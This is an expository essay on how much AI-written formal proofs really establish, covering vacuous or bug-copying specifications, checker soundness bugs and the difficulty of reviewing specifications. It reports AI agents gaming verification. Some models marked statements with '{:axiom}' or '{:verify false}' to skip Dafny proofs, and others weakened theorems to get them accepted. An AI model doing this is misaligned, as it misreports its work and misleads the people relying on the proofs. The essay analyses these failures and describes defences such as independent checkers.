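Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much AI-written proofs establish. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Programmers can give a function a postcondition, which is a condition that must hold when the function finishes, and Dafny tries to prove it automatically. The researchers separate three questions, which for a sorting routine would look like this:

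| Question | How the routine could fail | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the verifier accept the program? | Dafny can't complete the proof | Ran Dafny |
| Does any postcondition refer to the specification? | The specification defines "sorted", but no postcondition mentions it | Scanned the postconditions for names defined in the specification |
| Does the specification capture what people want? | It requires only that the output be in order | Ran the programs on hidden tests, and some postconditions on right and wrong answers |

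The first experiment reproduced an earlier method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a tool translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of the 164 short exercises in the HumanEval benchmark, and Dafny's verifier accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1%. This pass rate doesn't measure how many of the proofs were empty.

Of the 1,625 accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved only basic facts about them, such as that they eventually finish, and nothing general about their answers. Another 3.4% had a postcondition that didn't refer to the specification, and only 1.9% had one that did. On two larger sets of exercises, that last figure was 2.7% and 2.3%.

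The example program in the prompt had no postconditions, and Claude may have followed it, so these figures don't show that Claude tends to avoid them. The 1.9% is also a strict measure, because a postcondition such as "the result is twice x" can be good without naming anything in a separate specification. The 94.7% doesn't have this weakness. Most of the programs were probably fine, since 92.6% of all attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests, but the proofs gave little extra reason to rely on them.

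The second experiment used VCG, a system that the researchers built themselves. VCG rejects any verified component whose postconditions don't refer to the specification, so its programs always pass the second check. The researchers had it write programs in Rust for two sets of exercises:

| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified programs | 1,080 | 1,545 |
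| Verified programs that failed hidden tests | 124 (11.5%) | 229 (14.8%) |

Some of these failures may have come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests. But Vempaty and colleagues also applied stricter checks to the 1,316 verified VeriContest programs that passed their tests. These checks included running each postcondition to see whether it accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Only 535 programs (41%) passed, which suggests that most of the working programs had specifications that were wrong or too loose.

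A bad specification can also make the code worse, because the code must follow it to pass verification. In *VCG*, an account of its own system, Emergence AI reports that the system scored 14 to 16 percentage points lower on several sets of Python exercises than the same model asked once for ordinary code. The company blames specifications that misread the requirements, though it says the model may also have memorized some answers to these public exercises.

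### Specifications that copy the bug

If a model writes the specification after seeing the code, the specification may describe what the code does instead of what it should do. Suppose a sorting routine wrongly drops duplicates. A model that reads the routine might specify that each value appears once in the output, and the proof would then show that the faulty routine meets its specification.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote for faulty programs. Only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that was both well formed and consistent with the requirement. Verification usually failed on the faulty code, as it should, but some specifications let a faulty program pass. The models were misled by the faulty code more often than they wrote specifications that were merely too weak.

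AI models can also formally describe the wrong program. Tolmach and Klaus recount how researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping several computers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the one from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for matching the actual code.

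Agents have an incentive to make these mistakes if their only goal is an accepted proof, because weakening the theorem is often easier than fixing the program. In a small trial with ten Python functions, *TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 fell back on the simplest specification when it couldn't prove a complicated one. That model is old by now, but a better prover has the same incentive.

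### Bugs in systems that experts verified

Experts' proofs have had gaps too. For a 2017 study, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues tested and read the code of IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three distributed systems (programs that run on several computers at once) whose developers had proved them correct. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or give users wrong results.

Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the unproved code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the tools that ran the verification. The researchers looked for bugs in the proved protocols too, but found none. CompCert's known bugs were also outside its proved parts.

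So the proofs worked where they applied, and most of the problems came from wrong assumptions about what they didn't cover. Proofs about whole binaries, such as Anthropic's, remove many of these connections between proved and unproved code, but they don't help with the three bugs in the specifications. Specialists spent years developing these systems, so it would be surprising if unreviewed specifications that agents write in an afternoon were better.

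### When the checker is wrong

A proof assistant's kernel checks proofs separately from the tools that search for them, so it should reject an invalid proof even if those tools are buggy. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* calls this separation the de Bruijn criterion.

A soundness bug lets the kernel accept a false theorem, and a single one can make every theorem worthless. Suppose a kernel accepted a proof that 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any number n gives 0 = n, so all numbers are equal. An agent could then prove that any routine sorts correctly, because no entry would be larger than the next and the counts of each value in the input and output would match.

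Rocq has had about one critical bug a year. These bugs seldom did harm while people wrote the proofs, because a mathematician who proved 0 = 1 would normally report it. An AI agent may try thousands of proofs with the sole aim of getting one accepted, and it could come across such a bug and use it. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) says that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind.

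An agent can often cheat without finding a bug. Emergence AI reports that its models learned to mark statements with `{:axiom}` or `{:verify false}`, which make Dafny skip the proof. The company had to block these tricks before it dealt with weak postconditions.

Keles says a tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate a new Lean proof. People first write the theorem in one file without a proof, and the agent supplies a proof in another. Comparator checks that both files state the same theorem, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. The agent therefore can't replace the theorem with an easier one unnoticed.

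A second checker protects against bugs in the first. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, explains in an interview, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), that users can export a Lean proof as data and run it through several independent checkers. Two of these checkers have correctness proofs of their own, and a third such checker is on the way. To exploit a soundness bug, an agent would need one proof that every checker wrongly accepted, much as an attacker would need matching backdoors in two compilers to defeat Wheeler's test.

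*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) shows why this is useful. It describes AI agents building verified checkers with Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, in a version that had three known faults. Those faults don't undermine the system's guarantee, because the system accepts a result only if another checker that doesn't depend on Verus also accepts it.

With several checkers and a tool like comparator, a false proof seems a much smaller risk than a badly chosen theorem. Every sound checker would accept the proof about the routine that returns an empty list.

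### Whether a specification is easier to review

Keles is optimistic about formal verification but thinks people should stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the property that was proved, as in "this library never crashes on inputs under 64 MB". Anyone can understand a bug report and try to reproduce the bug. A proof makes a claim about every possible input, so an error in the definitions, the model of the machine or the prover can undermine the whole claim, and few people can spot such errors.

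People used to rely partly on reputation to judge whether a proof established enough. When researchers announced a verified compiler or kernel, others assumed that the property they had proved wasn't trivial, because the work took years and went through extensive peer review. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by a thousand, and reviewers can't examine each new project that closely.

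De Moura, by contrast, argues that people can concentrate on saying what they want. In The Peterman Post, he imagines a future in which a person writes a precise mathematical description and AI produces both the code and the proof. In his *Lean* slides, he adds that formal mathematics is easier to read than to write. Kleppmann similarly expects that writing a specification will be far quicker than writing a proof by hand.

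Data compression is a good case for this view. AI Engineer (2026) summarizes a talk about a project in which AI rewrote zlib in Lean over about a week. The main requirement takes one line:

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

The proof took 32,000 lines. Anyone with a little programming experience can read the requirement it establishes and see that it rules out losing data. But a pair of functions that return their input unchanged also meets that requirement, without compressing anything. Even when a specification is short and easy to read, readers can easily miss what it leaves out.

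Many specifications are long. seL4's abstract specification was more than half as long as its C code, and the Signal proofs depend on thousands of lines of specifications and definitions. Specifications in English can get long too. The programming blog Haskell for all criticizes a specification written for coding agents because much of it reads like code, and some of it is code.

Reading a formal specification also takes training. Congdon (2025) argues in *The Coming Need for Formal Specification* that reviewing an AI-written specification is useless unless the reviewer knows the proof system well enough to find holes in the specification. He also suggests that there are few experts in TLA+, a popular specification language. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directed a fleet of AI agents and a proof checker verified their theorems, but that person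 was a specialist in formal methods.

De Moura's argument is strongest for software like sorting, compression and encryption, where a few lines can state most of what matters. Keles compares such software to a car's engine and a user interface to the car's seat, for which no formula defines a correct design. A booking system has parts of both kinds. "No two customers get the same seat" is short and worth proving, while a complete specification might be as long as the program. Keles proposes naming the property, which would at least stop anyone from mistaking it for a complete specification.

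### What a person still has to read

For the sorting routine, the theorem might be one line:

sorted(output) and same_values(input, output).

A reader also has to look up both definitions, and any definitions that they use. If the agent had defined `sorted` to be true of every list, the line would look the same but establish much less. The reader then has to check the assumptions, the list of axioms, and the model of the machine or language, unless it is a shared one that experts have already examined. The reader doesn't need to read the proof itself.

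AI can help with this reading, but some kinds of help require more trust than others. A model can translate the theorem back into English, but this check can fail. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a case in which researchers were translating formulas from a mathematical reference work into formal statements. One theorem's translation back into English had been judged faithful, but the theorem was vacuous because two of its assumptions about the zeros of certain functions contradicted each other. In other research that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications for Verus.

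*Beyond LLM Judge* uses a mechanical check for this problem. A program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless symbol and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict one another. This check would catch the theorem about 3ˣ = 5 if its proof relied only on the impossible assumption, but it wouldn't catch the empty sorting routine, whose specification is merely too weak.

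A model can help expose a weak specification by looking for wrong programs that meet it. If a company's agent replies with `return []`, an employee can run it and see the problem without knowing formal logic. The employee doesn't have to trust the agent, because a bad counterexample only wastes time. But if the agent finds nothing, that is weak evidence that the specification is complete.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* reports some success with this approach. Independent reviews that produced concrete counterexamples found specification errors that the original agents' tests had missed. "Independent" here means the reviewing agents ran separately and couldn't see the others' output. The researchers acknowledge that using a second family of models would reduce the risk of shared mistakes, and that their examples don't show how often the method works.

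Two models could also write specifications separately. A prover can then look for an output that one specification allows and the other forbids. If one requires only that the output list be in order and the other also requires it to contain the same values as the input, an empty list returned for a nonempty input satisfies only the first. Both specifications might still leave out the same requirement, which this comparison would not reveal.

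People disagree about how far this could go. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a contributor to a system safety mailing list suggests that people may eventually write only a broad description of what a system is for, while independent AIs review every detailed specification. The contributor argues that most applications aren't new, and reports that Claude pointed out financial features the contributor had never heard of. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues instead that knowing what a person wants may be inseparable from being human, so people may not be able to outsource wanting.

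For a booking system, both could be partly right. A model may well point out that such systems need a rule for unpaid reservations, which would help a manager who hadn't thought of it. But other companies' systems don't show whether this company would rather annoy slow payers or leave seats empty. The model could present the manager with a particular case: "A customer reserves the last seat and hasn't paid after ten minutes. Another customer wants it. Who gets it?" The manager can answer without reading any mathematics. Vempaty and colleagues are working on a way to turn examples from a request into formal statements that the specification must satisfy, so the manager's answer could become one of those statements.
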